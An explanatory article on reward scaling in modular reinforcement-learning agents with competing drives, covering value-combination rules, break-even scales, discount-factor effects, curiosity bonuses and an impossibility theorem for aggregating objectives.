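# Reward scale and normalization in agents with several competing drives

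## How an agent with several value modules chooses an action

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and over many tries learns to act in ways that bring more reward. The textbook agent has one stream of reward, but a household robot may have to clean the floor and keep its battery charged, and an animal has to eat and avoid predators. One way to build an agent with several such drives is to give each drive its own learner, called a module, and choose every action by combining what the modules have learned.

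Researchers were building agents of this kind by the 1990s, and the idea is still in use. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an agent with four controllers (stabilize, avoid, approach, explore). Each outputs a proposed movement and a priority number, and an arbiter turns the priorities into weights for blending the movements.

An agent with several value modules needs an exchange rate between its drives, which a single-reward agent does not need. If food earns 1 point, the designer must decide how many points escaping a predator should earn, and often does so while thinking about one module at a time.

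### Rewards, values and policies

Simpkins (2017) explains the standard terms in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*. At each time step the agent is in some state, which is the information about the environment that is relevant to its decision. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state.

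A good policy looks past the next reward. The usual yardstick is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k+1}$$

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a common setting, a reward of 1 counts as 1 on the next step, 0.9 on the step after that, and about 0.39 on the tenth step.

The action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then carries on with its policy. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy needs no further planning, since it can look up the current state and take the action with the highest number. It can also learn these numbers from experience alone, without a model of how the environment works. After each step, the method known as Q-learning nudges the old estimate toward what just happened:

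$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The bracketed term is the difference between a new estimate and the old one. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state s′. The learning rate α sets how much of this difference is added to the old estimate. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one. This change has a modest effect when a single module controls the agent, but it matters a good deal when several modules share control.

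### The bunny, the food and the wolf

Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, use a small world adapted from earlier research by Nathan Sprague and Dana Ballard. A bunny can move north, south, east or west on a grid that also contains food and a wolf. When the bunny reaches the food, it eats, and new food appears elsewhere. When the wolf catches the bunny, the bunny reappears in another place and the simulation continues.

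On a five-by-five grid, the bunny can be in 25 positions. The bunny and wolf together have 25 × 25 = 625 combinations of positions, and adding the food makes 15,625. A single learner has to estimate a value for each of the four actions in every one of these states, which makes 62,500 values. In a modular agent, the food module needs only the positions of the bunny and food, and the wolf module needs only those of the bunny and wolf. Each module has 625 states, so the two tables together hold 5,000 values. Another object, such as a mate to pursue, would multiply the single learner's states by 25 again, to 390,625, while the modular agent would need one more table of 625 states. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* gives the same exponential growth as a reason why ordinary reinforcement learning struggles to model human behavior, since natural scenes contain many objects that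 matter at once.

After each move the bunny makes, each module updates its own table using that move, its part of the new state, and its own reward. Simpkins and Isbell gave the food module a reward of 1.0 for eating and −0.1 for every step without food. They gave the wolf module −1.0 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every other step.

Because the food module's input leaves out the wolf, the module can give exactly the same value to a path to the food that runs past the wolf and a path that runs around it. Neither module represents how much danger a meal is worth, so the agent makes that trade-off only when it combines their values.

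### Combining drives in the reward or at the action

A designer could avoid having to combine values from separate modules by adding the rewards first and training one learner on the total. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs. The agent moved around a grid holding four resources and had four internal levels, like blood sugar or hydration, that drained slowly and rose when the agent stood on the matching resource. One version was a single neural network rewarded for reducing the combined shortfall across all four levels. The other had four smaller networks, one per need, and chose the action with the highest total of their Q-values. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

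The single network needed a well-tuned period of random exploration at the start to do well. The modular agent matched or beat it with random moves only 1% of the time. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that conflict between modules produces exploration, because while one module's values dominate, the others gather experience in places their own values would never have led to. Halfway through training, the researchers also froze one internal level at 20, far outside the range the networks had encountered. The single network could no longer keep the other three levels steady and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady. This is a toy world, but the comparison was not set up to favor the modular agent, since the researchers had picked the discount factor that suited the single network best. A later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*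 (2023), extends the argument to human psychology, suggesting that similar pressures may explain why people have long described themselves as made up of several selves.

In the 2022 experiment, all four levels started at 0.5 and had a target of 5, and all four modules used the same reward formula. Their rewards were therefore comparable by construction, which made the exchange rate between them easy to overlook. With the settings used, each module's reward is the drop in the squared distance from its target. The designers' choice to square the distance gives severe shortages priority over mild ones. For example, raising a level from 1 to 2 gives a reward of 16 − 9 = 7, while raising it from 4 to 5 gives a reward of 1.

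### Adding the values or obeying the largest

Two basic rules turn several modules' values into one action. Summed-value selection, which also goes by the name greatest mass, adds up all the modules' values for each action and takes the action with the largest total:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_i Q_i(s_i, a)$$

The subscript on s marks that each module i has its own view of the state. Winner-take-all selection finds the largest single value that any module holds for any action and executes that action:

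$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \max_i Q_i(s_i, a)$$

*Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (Humphrys, 1996) discusses both rules and gives a small example that shows how they differ. The two lower rows of the table show the results of applying the formulas to his numbers.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Module A | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Module B | 0 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Largest single value | 1.1 | 1.0 |

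Winner-take-all selection chooses action 1, by which module A gains a tenth of a point and module B loses nine tenths. Summing chooses action 2. In the thesis chapter *W=Q (Maximize the Best Happiness)*, Humphrys compares the winner-take-all rule to what economists call a Nietzschean welfare function, which rates an arrangement only by how well off the best-off person is. Summing corresponds to the utilitarian welfare function.

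Summing can also produce a compromise that neither module would reach alone. Suppose the food module values north at 1.0, east at 0.8 and south at 0, while the wolf module values them at 0, 0.7 and 0.9. The totals are 1.0, 1.5 and 0.9, so the bunny goes east.

The weakness of summing shows up as the number of modules grows. If six modules each stand to gain 1 from an action and a seventh stands to lose 5, the sum favors the action, even if the seventh can never recover from its loss. Humphrys also expected a summing agent to dither, keeping most modules moderately satisfied and finishing nothing. He did not test summing, but he did test winner-take-all selection in a simulated house where a robot had to pick up dirt, put out fires, follow strangers, keep out of the family's way and return to its charger. Winner-take-all selection scored 15.3 points per 100 steps, against 6.3 for a single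 learner and 8.6 for a hand-written program with a strict order of priorities, though only after a genetic algorithm had searched for good reward sizes for the eight modules. A rule that obeys whichever module has the most to lose scored 18.2. Humphrys thinks winner-take-all selection did well because cases like the one in the table hardly came up in his house. All the actions were movements, so when two of them were about equally good for one module, they usually led in about the same direction and were about equally good for the other module too.

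For agents that choose actions by summing their modules' values, *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) showed that the agent reaches a globally optimal policy if every module learns by Sarsa, but not if the modules learn by Q-learning. Q-learning updates each module's values using the best next action for that module alone. The food module's values are therefore computed as if the bunny will head straight for the food, which is false whenever the wolf module's values steer it away. Sarsa's values are based on the actions the bunny actually takes, including any detours.

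"Optimal" here means optimal for the sum of the modules' rewards. The theorem takes the size of each module's rewards as given, and Simpkins and Isbell add the condition that the modules' reward scales must be comparable.

### Why a module's rewards have no natural size

Multiplying all the food module's rewards by a positive constant c multiplies every term in the return by c, and therefore every return and every Q-value. The order of the actions in each state doesn't change, so the module's best policy stays the same. Humphrys proves this in *3-reward (or more) reward functions*, an appendix to the same thesis, and compares it to changing the "unit of measurement". A negative constant would reverse the order of the actions.

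Multiplying all of a module's rewards by the same positive constant c does not change its behavior when it runs alone, but changing the ratios between them can. For example, suppose the bunny can have either a lettuce worth 0.5 on the next step or a carrot worth 1 eight steps after that. With γ at 0.9, the carrot is worth 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 now, so the bunny chooses the lettuce. If both rewards double, it still chooses the lettuce, by 1.0 to 0.86. If only the carrot's reward doubles, it chooses the carrot, by 0.86 to 0.5. A designer can therefore check the ratios by watching the module run alone, but cannot tell whether c should be 1 or 1,000, because c affects only the joint choice with other modules.

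Adding a constant to every reward is harmless in the same way, at least in a world that never ends, like the bunny's, but its effect on the agent's choice depends on the selection rule. The food module's rewards amount to a constant −0.1 per step plus a bonus of 1.1 for eating. At γ = 0.9, the constant lowers all the module's values by 0.1 × 10 = 1. The wolf module's 0.1 per step raises all its values by 1. When the agent adds the modules' values, these shifts are equal for every action and cancel out. Under winner-take-all selection, the wolf module would start with a lead of 2 solely because of the rewards the designers chose for "nothing happened".

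Shelton, in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the difficulty with a home entertainment system that picks television programs and has a dial for each resident to reward it. Each resident rates programs consistently, but one may habitually turn the dial twice as far as another. Shelton argues that this should not give that resident twice the control over the television.

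### Where scale enters

If each module has its own table or network, as in the bunny's case, reward scale directly affects which action the agent chooses. A module with larger rewards learns larger values, which count for more in the sum or the maximum. It affects the other modules' learning only indirectly, by influencing the agent's actions and therefore the experience those modules learn from.

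Reward scale can also affect learning when the modules share a neural network. Many deep learning agents have one common body with several output layers, or value heads, each of which predicts the value of one reward. Training adjusts the body to reduce all the heads' prediction errors at once, typically by reducing their squares. If one head's rewards become ten times larger, its errors grow about tenfold and its squared errors about a hundredfold, so most of the adjustment to the shared body reduces that head's errors. The other heads' values may then be inaccurate, and reweighting them when the agent chooses an action cannot correct this.

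Finally, a designer may add the rewards into one number and train a single policy on the total. The relative scales are then part of the task itself, and there are no separate values to reweight later. Shelton notes that the sum loses information, since a reward of 2 for two people watching doesn't show which two, and that changing the weighting may mean learning the solution again from scratch. By Russell and Zimdars's result, a modular agent with Sarsa modules and summed selection aims at the same total, so it still depends on the relative scales of the rewards, though it keeps each module's values separate enough to inspect.

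Designers who add rewards together know that the sizes matter. In *MLREF* (2026), a language model writes four to six reward functions for a task, each covering one aspect of it. The model's instructions suggest squeezing a reward into a fixed range, and they require each reward squeezed this way to have its own temperature, a constant that sets how sharply the squeezed reward responds. The model picks these constants as it writes the code.

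## What multiplying one module's rewards does to the choice

Multiplying all the wolf module's rewards by a constant c also multiplies all its values by c. The module running alone would make the same moves as before, but the bunny combines these values with the food module's, so it may now take a different route. How large c must be to change the route depends on the selection rule and the modules' values in that state.

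### The break-even scale

Suppose that in one state the two modules hold these values:

| | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food module | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Wolf module | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

North leads to the food and close to the wolf, south leads away from both, and east is a compromise. Multiplying the wolf module's rewards by c gives totals of 1.0 + 0.2c for north, 0.7 + 0.6c for east and 0.2 + 0.7c for south. North beats east when 0.3 > 0.4c, or c < 0.75, and east beats south when 0.5 > 0.1c, or c < 5. A bunny that picks the highest total therefore goes north when c is below 0.75, east when it is between 0.75 and 5, and south when it is above 5.

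Winner-take-all selection uses only each module's highest value, 1.0 for north and 0.7c for south. It switches from north to south at c = 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and never picks east, because east is neither module's best move.

| c | Total for north | Total for east | Total for south | Summing picks | Winner-take-all picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.55 | North | North |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 0.90 | East | North |
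| 2 | 1.40 | 1.90 | 1.60 | East | South |
| 6 | 2.20 | 4.30 | 4.40 | South | South |

The same steps work for any two actions. If the food module values action a above action b, and the wolf module values b above a, then the summed choice between them flips at

$$c^* = \frac{Q_{\text{food}}(a) - Q_{\text{food}}(b)}{Q_{\text{wolf}}(b) - Q_{\text{wolf}}(a)}$$

With more than two modules, the numerator is the combined gap of all the modules except the one being rescaled. The formula contains only differences between values, called action gaps, and a module's effective weight in a summed choice is its stated weight multiplied by its gaps. Adding 1 to every wolf value at c = 1 raises all three totals by 1, so the summing bunny still goes east. Under winner-take-all selection, the same change raises the wolf module's highest value from 0.7 to 1.7, and the bunny goes south instead of north.

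The break-even scale changes from state to state because the gaps do. If the wolf is far away, the wolf module's values might be 0.66, 0.70 and 0.71. The module still ranks the moves in the same order, but its gaps are a tenth of what they were, so the summed choice flips at scales of 7.5 and 50 instead of 0.75 and 5. This is sensible, since a distant wolf should have less influence on the route. Winner-take-all selection flips at 1/0.71, or about 1.41, almost the same scale as when the wolf was close. Under this rule, a scale that makes the bunny flee a nearby wolf would also make it flee a distant one.

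The formula treats the modules' values as fixed. A designer can compute the break-even points from the tables after training if the modules use Q-learning, but with Sarsa a change of route also shifts the values, so the old break-even points become approximate.

### Reward size as a module's strength

In the 1990s Humphrys designed his simulated house robot mainly by adjusting the size of each module's rewards. In *W-learning with subspaces (test in House Robot)*, he treats that size as the module's strength within the robot. For example, a module that avoids predators proposes the same actions whether the penalty for a visible predator is 10 or 0.1, but with a penalty of 10 it wins far more of its contests with other modules.

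The proof covers modules with just two reward levels, r when some event happens and s on every other step, with r greater than s. Over an endless run, the discounted weights of all future steps add up to 1/(1−γ). Let G(a) be the part of that total that falls on steps with the event, if the module starts with action a. Then

$$Q(a) = r\,G(a) + s\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - G(a)\right), \qquad Q(a) - Q(b) = (r - s)\,\big(G(a) - G(b)\big)$$

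The sign of the difference depends only on G, so the module's best action is the same for any r greater than s. The size of the difference is proportional to r − s, so it is half as large for a module that earns 10 for its event and 9 otherwise as for one that earns 2 and 0. In Simpkins and Isbell's rewards for the bunny, r − s is 1.1 for both the food and wolf modules, so the two are equally strong by this measure.

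Humphrys wanted his house robot's modules to have unequal strengths, but poorly chosen strengths could make the robot behave badly. One of its eight modules was rewarded whenever a wall lay in the same direction as on the previous step. The surest way to collect that reward was to stand still with a wall in view. Humphrys writes that if this module's reward were 1 and all the others' were 0.001, the robot would spend all its time stationary. The other modules would still have learned how to put out fires and pick up dirt, but they would almost never win control.

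To find a good balance by hand, Humphrys suggests raising a neglected module's reward until the module wins the one or two states it really needs. If the reward keeps rising, the module wins more and more states until it dominates. His shortcut is to train each module once, with a reward of 1, and then multiply its finished table of values by each reward size the designer wants to try. This works because the modules use Q-learning and multiplying the rewards multiplies the values.

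The shortcut does not extend to the contest between modules. In W-learning, Humphrys's own selection method, each module competes using an estimate of what it loses when the robot executes another module's action. That loss depends on which module is winning. Larger rewards can put one module in the lead, and its actions can then cause a third module such a large loss that the third module takes over. Humphrys therefore reran the contest for every set of reward sizes.

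Humphrys automated the search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the better candidates. It evolved a population of 60 sets of reward sizes over 30 generations, using a separate formula for the whole robot to score each set. The table gives the sizes he reports for the two best-scoring selection rules, winner-take-all and the rule that follows the module with the most to lose.

| Module's goal | Size under winner-take-all | Size under "most to lose" |
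|---|---|---|
| Pick up dirt | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Put out fires | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Identify people | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Keep strangers in sight | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Keep out of the family's way | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| Reach open space | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Reach the charger | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Stay by a wall | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Robot's score per 100 steps | 15.3 | 18.2 |

The module for keeping out of the family's way shows the largest increase from the first column to the second, probably for the same reason that adding 1 to the wolf values mattered. This module earns its reward on every step when no family member is in the way. With Humphrys's discount factor of 0.6, a reward of 0.74 on every step has a discounted value of 0.74 × 2.5 = 1.85, more than the reward of 1 for putting out a single fire. Under winner-take-all selection, the module would have controlled the robot in rooms with no family in them. The "most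 to lose" rule counts only the module's gaps, which are close to zero in an empty room, so a large reward does no harm there.

Each column comes from one coarse search, so some of the other differences may be luck, but the rewards don't match how much each goal matters. The scoring formula gave 5 points for putting out a fire and 1 for picking up dirt, yet the best-scoring robot had a dirt reward more than twice its fire reward. Its charger reward was only 0.01. In another collection with the same charger reward, Humphrys found that the module for reaching open space took the robot past its charger often enough.

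Humphrys objected to normalizing the modules' values because it would remove this way of adjusting their strength. Simpkins and Isbell instead treated sensitivity to scale as a fault and tested for it by multiplying one module's rewards by ten in the bunny's world.

### Raising one reward out of three

The two-level proof fails for a module with three or more reward levels, such as the one that had to choose between a lettuce and a carrot. Suppose a module earns a top reward r₁ for its best event, a smaller reward r₂ for a good event, and 0 otherwise. The gap between two actions is now a sum of two terms:

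$$Q(a) - Q(b) = r_1\,\big(G_1(a) - G_1(b)\big) + r_2\,\big(G_2(a) - G_2(b)\big)$$

Here G₁ and G₂ are the discounted amounts of each event that follow an action. If action a leads to more of the best event and action b leads to more of the good one, the two terms have opposite signs, and raising r₁ alone can change which term is larger in magnitude.

In an example from Humphrys, one action brings the good reward, r₂, on each of the first four steps, and the other brings the best reward, r₁, only on the fifth. With γ = 0.9, the four good rewards are worth (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) × r₂, or about 3.44 r₂, and the best reward is worth 0.9⁴ × r₁, or about 0.66 r₁. The module's own policy therefore switches to the second action when r₁ exceeds about 5.2 r₂. The same break-even formula applies, with the two kinds of event in place of the two modules.

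A designer who wants to strengthen a drive with several reward levels should therefore multiply all of them by the same factor. Raising only the top one may change the module's policy, and it doesn't reliably make the module stronger. In W-learning, for example, the new policy might propose the same action as the current winner. The module's loss, which determines its strength in the competition for control, would then be zero.

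### When curiosity is the second drive

A single learner faces the same trade-off when its reward is the sum of two sources. The most common case is an exploration bonus, also called curiosity or an intrinsic reward, which the training algorithm pays the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. It helps in tasks where random moves almost never lead to a reward. The agent learns from

$$r_t = r^{E}_t + \lambda\, r^{I}_t$$

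where rᴱ is the task reward, rᴵ is the bonus, and the coefficient λ sets the exchange rate between them.

Before the agent has found any task reward, its estimated task gaps are close to zero, so the break-even λ is also close to zero and even a tiny bonus determines where the agent goes. Once it has found the task reward, λ matters a great deal. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the weighted sum as a way to solve a constrained problem, in which the agent maximizes task reward while doing a required amount of exploration. If the bonus persists, it may bias the trained policy away from the best one for the task.

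The bonus can also change size while λ stays fixed. Many bonuses measure a network's error in predicting what the agent sees, so they shrink as the agent becomes familiar with a place. *Adventurer* (2025) notes that a bonus can differ greatly in scale from the task reward and vary over time, and its method normalizes the bonus before applying the coefficient.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, built a small world to show how a bonus can draw an agent away from its task. A spot at the top of the map gives 1 point for every step the agent spends there. A corridor at the bottom holds red dots that move to random places at the start of every episode, so they never become familiar and keep giving a bonus. An agent trained on the sum of the task reward and the bonus could settle in the corridor without finding the goal, and on average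 it did worse than an agent trained on the task reward alone.

They then tested 61 Atari games, a standard benchmark for learning algorithms. Their bonus, random network distillation, rewards the agent for reaching states where a trained network fails to predict the output of a fixed random network. With the same bonus coefficient in every game, a run with the bonus had a 0.49 chance of outscoring a run without it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are very rare, the bonus raised the average score from 0.2 to 2,280. In *James Bond*, it cut the score from 13,416 to 3,972.

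Tuning λ for each game is difficult because task rewards come in different units. The value of λ that made the bonus about as large as the task reward was 5 in *Venture*, 23 in *James Bond* and 388 in *Enduro*. Matching the sizes greatly improved the score in *James Bond* but lowered it in *Yars' Revenge*. The break-even formula would lead one to expect such mixed results, because two rewards can have the same average size and very different action gaps.

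Whether the same bonus helps also depends on how much guidance the task reward already provides. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to find and remember an invisible path, with λ fixed at 0.03. When the only task reward was for finishing, a novelty bonus raised the success rate of one network type, RetNet, from 16% to 56%. When the task also gave a reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the path, the same bonus lowered RetNet's success rate from 75% to 61%.

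In another version, the agent lost 1/128 of a point for each step off the path. The best policy was still to find the path, but without a bonus, this small penalty led every network to settle on behavior that never succeeded. With the bonus, RetNet's success rate was 55%.

### Constraining the bonus

Chen and colleagues' remedy, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), adjusts the exchange rate during training. It trains a mixed policy on the task reward plus the bonus, and a second policy on the task reward alone. The constraint is that the mixed policy must earn as much task reward as the best policy for the task alone. Since nobody knows what that best policy would earn, the second policy stands in for it. The mixed policy learns from

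$$(1+\alpha)\,r^{E}_t + r^{I}_t, \qquad \alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \beta\,\big(J_E(\text{mixed}) - J_E(\text{task-only})\big)$$

where J_E is the task reward a policy collects and β is a step size. If the mixed policy falls behind, α rises and the task reward counts for more. If it pulls ahead, α falls and the bonus regains influence. In the world with the red dots, α fell for about the first half million steps, leveled off as the agent found the goal, and then rose.

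On the Atari games, EIPO had a 0.65 chance of outscoring training on the task reward alone. It averaged 15,352 in *James Bond* and 2,485 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, so it kept the benefit of the bonus in one game and avoided its harm in the other. Much of that gain may come from a simpler part of EIPO, rescaling the task rewards by a running measure of their spread. A fixed bonus with this rescaling scored 13,474 and 2,500 on the same two games. Across all 61 games, however, EIPO beat the rescaled version in most trials, as well as a version that faded the bonus out on a fixed schedule.

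EIPO still depends somewhat on the initial scales. Chen and colleagues started α at 0.5 in every game and limited how far each update could move it, so a bonus that began many times too large could dominate for a long time. EIPO also cannot switch the bonus off completely, which is why it did poorly in *Enduro* with a different curiosity bonus. In *Kaboom!*, the screen flashes bright colors when the player dies, so that bonus rewarded dying. EIPO reduced the harm there but did not eliminate it.

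*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) adapted the idea to robots. Engineers often add hints to a robot's task reward, such as points for moving a hand toward a handle, and then spend a lot of time balancing them. In the paper's method, HEPO, the policy must earn at least as much task reward as a policy trained only on the hints. Across 29 simulated tasks, HEPO had a 62% chance of beating the hints-only policy. EIPO did better than training on the task reward alone but did not beat the hints-only policy, probably because a task-only policy often learns little in these tasks and is therefore easy to match.

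Lee and colleagues also asked twelve graduate students to write reward functions for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. On a scale where 1 is the result of training on the experts' reward function, training on the students' functions scored 0.44 with the ordinary method and 0.94 with HEPO. Some of the students' functions had mostly the same terms as the experts' but different weights. One gave a penalty for large movements a weight of 1, where the experts had used 7.5. HEPO requires training two policies and is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

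Other recent methods drop the single coefficient. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, train a small network to set a bonus weight between 0.1 and 2 for each state. It learns to give larger weights where the bonus tends to precede task reward. In four of five grid worlds, agents learned faster and more steadily with this method than with fixed weights. In the fifth, a large empty room, the agent almost never received task reward, so the network had little to learn from and its weights stayed near their starting value. The method needs some task reward to learn useful weights, and the hardest exploration problems provide almost none.

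Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, keep the bonus separate instead of adding it to the task reward. Their algorithm makes several copies of the current policy and trains each copy for a few updates on its own bonus. It then measures how much task reward the copies collect and adjusts the original policy so that its future copies will collect more. It beat the methods they compared it with in grid worlds and continuous control tasks. The scale of the bonus still matters, because multiplying a bonus by ten in their update rule makes each copy's steps ten times larger, just as a tenfold learning rate would. The scale therefore determines how far the copies move from the original policy.

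## Discount factors, horizons and event frequency as hidden weights

A designer who gives every module the same reward numbers may still give one module most of the influence. A module's values also depend on its discount factor, how often its rewards come, how long a time step lasts and how many modules pursue the same drive.

### How a longer horizon raises a module's values

Suppose the bunny's food module uses γ = 0.99, because food may be far away, and its wolf module uses γ = 0.9, because only a nearby wolf is dangerous. Their effective horizons are about 100 and 10 steps. A reward of 1 on every step has a value of 1/(1−γ), which is 100 for the food module and 10 for the wolf module, so it counts 10 times as much for food. A single reward of 1 after 50 steps has a value of γ⁵⁰, which is about 0.61 for the food module and 0.005 for the wolf module, so it counts nearly 120 times as much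 for food.

Unlike the reward scale, the discount factor also affects what a module does when it runs alone. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives the example of a fork in a path. The left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately, and the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, for a discounted total of 50γ − 50γ². The right branch is better only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. A designer who weakens a module by shortening its horizon may therefore also change its goal.

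### Multiplying by 1−γ

The obvious repair is to multiply each module's values by its own 1−γ. A steady reward of 1 per step then has a value of 1 at any horizon. Single rewards do not come out equal:

| Reward | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9, times 0.1 | γ = 0.99, times 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on every step | 10 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 on the next step | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 after a delay of 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.035 | 0.009 |
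| 1 after a delay of 24 steps | 0.080 | 0.79 | 0.0080 | 0.0079 |
| 1 after a delay of 50 steps | 0.005 | 0.61 | 0.0005 | 0.006 |

After the correction, the short-horizon module values a reward on the next step ten times as much as the long-horizon module does. The two modules value a reward equally at a delay of about 24 steps, where (0.99/0.9)ᵏ reaches 10. Beyond that, the long-horizon module values it more, by a factor of about 12 at 50 steps. Because the ratio changes with the delay, no constant multiplier can equalize the modules at every delay.

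Multiplying by 1−γ can even worsen the imbalance between modules, because a summed choice depends on action gaps. If a step toward a reward leaves a delay of 4 steps and a step away from it leaves a delay of 6, the gap is γ⁴ − γ⁶, which is 0.125 at γ = 0.9 and 0.019 at γ = 0.99. The short-horizon module already has the larger gap because it discounts delay more heavily, and the correction increases its lead from a factor of 6.5 to a factor of 65. The correction suits modules whose actions decide whether a steady stream of reward continues, but not those whose actions mostly decide how soon a single reward arrives.

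### Event frequency, time steps and duplicate modules

A module that receives a reward of 1 every n steps, starting on the next step, has a value of 1/(1−γⁿ). With γ = 0.99, that is 100 for a reward on every step and about 2.5 for a reward every 50 steps. Multiplying both values by 1−γ turns them into weighted averages of reward per step but keeps the 40-fold ratio. A drive that is seldom rewarded, such as escaping a rare predator, therefore has small values unless the designer gives it larger rewards.

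Tuning each module's horizon separately changes the balance between drives again. Samiei and colleagues trained an agent to collect 40 items from two clusters on a grid, using ten discount factors between 0.5 and 1. The best was 0.938 (a horizon of 16 steps) when the clusters were tight and 0.969 (32 steps) when the items were widely scattered. Fewer items per cluster also favored higher discount factors. A designer who picks the best γ for each module alone will therefore tend to give drives with rare, scattered rewards longer horizons, which raise the value of distant rewards. This partly offsets the effect of event frequency, but the designer doesn't set the size of the offset.

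The length of a time step matters because γ applies per step. Suppose a robot chooses an action 10 times a second with γ = 0.99, and an engineer speeds it up to 40 times a second. Its horizon shrinks from 10 seconds to 2.5. Taking the fourth root of γ, about 0.9975, restores the 10 seconds. But a module that earns 1 point for each step spent on the charger then earns four times as many points per second, and the value of staying there rises from 100 to about 400. The value of a single event that earns 1 point doesn't change. To keep the old balance, the engineer also has to divide the per-step rewards by four.

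Duplicating a module increases its weight in summed-value selection. In the earlier example, the food module's value was highest for north, the wolf module's for south and the sum for east. Adding a second copy of the food module has the same effect as halving the wolf module's rewards. The totals become 2.2 for north, 2.0 for east and 1.1 for south, so the bunny goes north, past the wolf. Exact copies don't affect winner-take-all selection, since they don't change the largest value. Few designers would copy a module on purpose, but an agent with one module for "avoid wolves" and another for "stay near the burrow" may have near-duplicates.

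### The agent that always plans to work tomorrow

Different discount factors also cause a problem that no choice of fixed weights can solve. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates it with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 in a play objective with γ = 0.5, and work earns 0.3 in a work objective with γ = 0.9. The agent values each path by adding its values under the two objectives:

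| Path | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

The best path is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Seen from today, tomorrow's play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and tomorrow's work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent plans to work tomorrow. The next day, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so the agent plays and again plans to start work the day after. It therefore plays every day, which is the worst of the four paths.

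An agent that sums two modules' values does the same. Today's action does not affect which choices are available later, so the gap between the two actions' values is always 0.5 in the play module and 0.3 in the work module. This holds whether the modules learn by Q-learning or Sarsa, so Russell and Zimdars's guarantee for summed Sarsa modules needs a common discount factor. Multiplying each module's values by 1−γ changes the gaps to 0.25 for play and 0.03 for work. With this scaling, the agent plans to play for four days and start work on the fifth, but it makes the same plan again each day and never starts work. Multiplying the original work rewards by more than 5/3 makes the agent work every day, for a value of 3.00 under the original weights. No fixed weight produces the best path, because the agent faces the same state every day and so always acts the same way.

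Mathematical work on this behavior long predates deep learning. A *Markov decision process* is a world in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* proves that when the goal is to maximize a sum of rewards with different discount factors, there may be no stationary policy (one that depends only on the current state) that comes arbitrarily close to the best, even with finitely many states and actions. According to *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards*, however, there is an optimal policy that becomes stationary after some step, as "play once, then work forever" does.

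### Pitis's impossibility theorem

Pitis proves that the trouble is not peculiar to adding values. He starts from four axioms about how an agent that combines several objectives should rank its options, which are possible futures:

1. The ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for choice under uncertainty. It has no cycles, mixing two options with the same third option in the same proportion does not reverse their order, and an option ranked between two others is never beyond comparison with a gamble on them. A ranking like this can always be expressed as the expected value of some function V.
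2. The ranking is dynamically consistent. The agent prefers one plan for tomorrow to another today exactly when it will prefer that plan tomorrow.
3. If two options are equally good under every objective, they are equally good for the agent (Pareto indifference).
4. The method works for any objectives that satisfy the first two axioms, and each objective can make some difference to the combined ranking.

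The theorem is that no combined ranking satisfies all four if there are at least three distinct policies, none of which is a random mixture of the other two.

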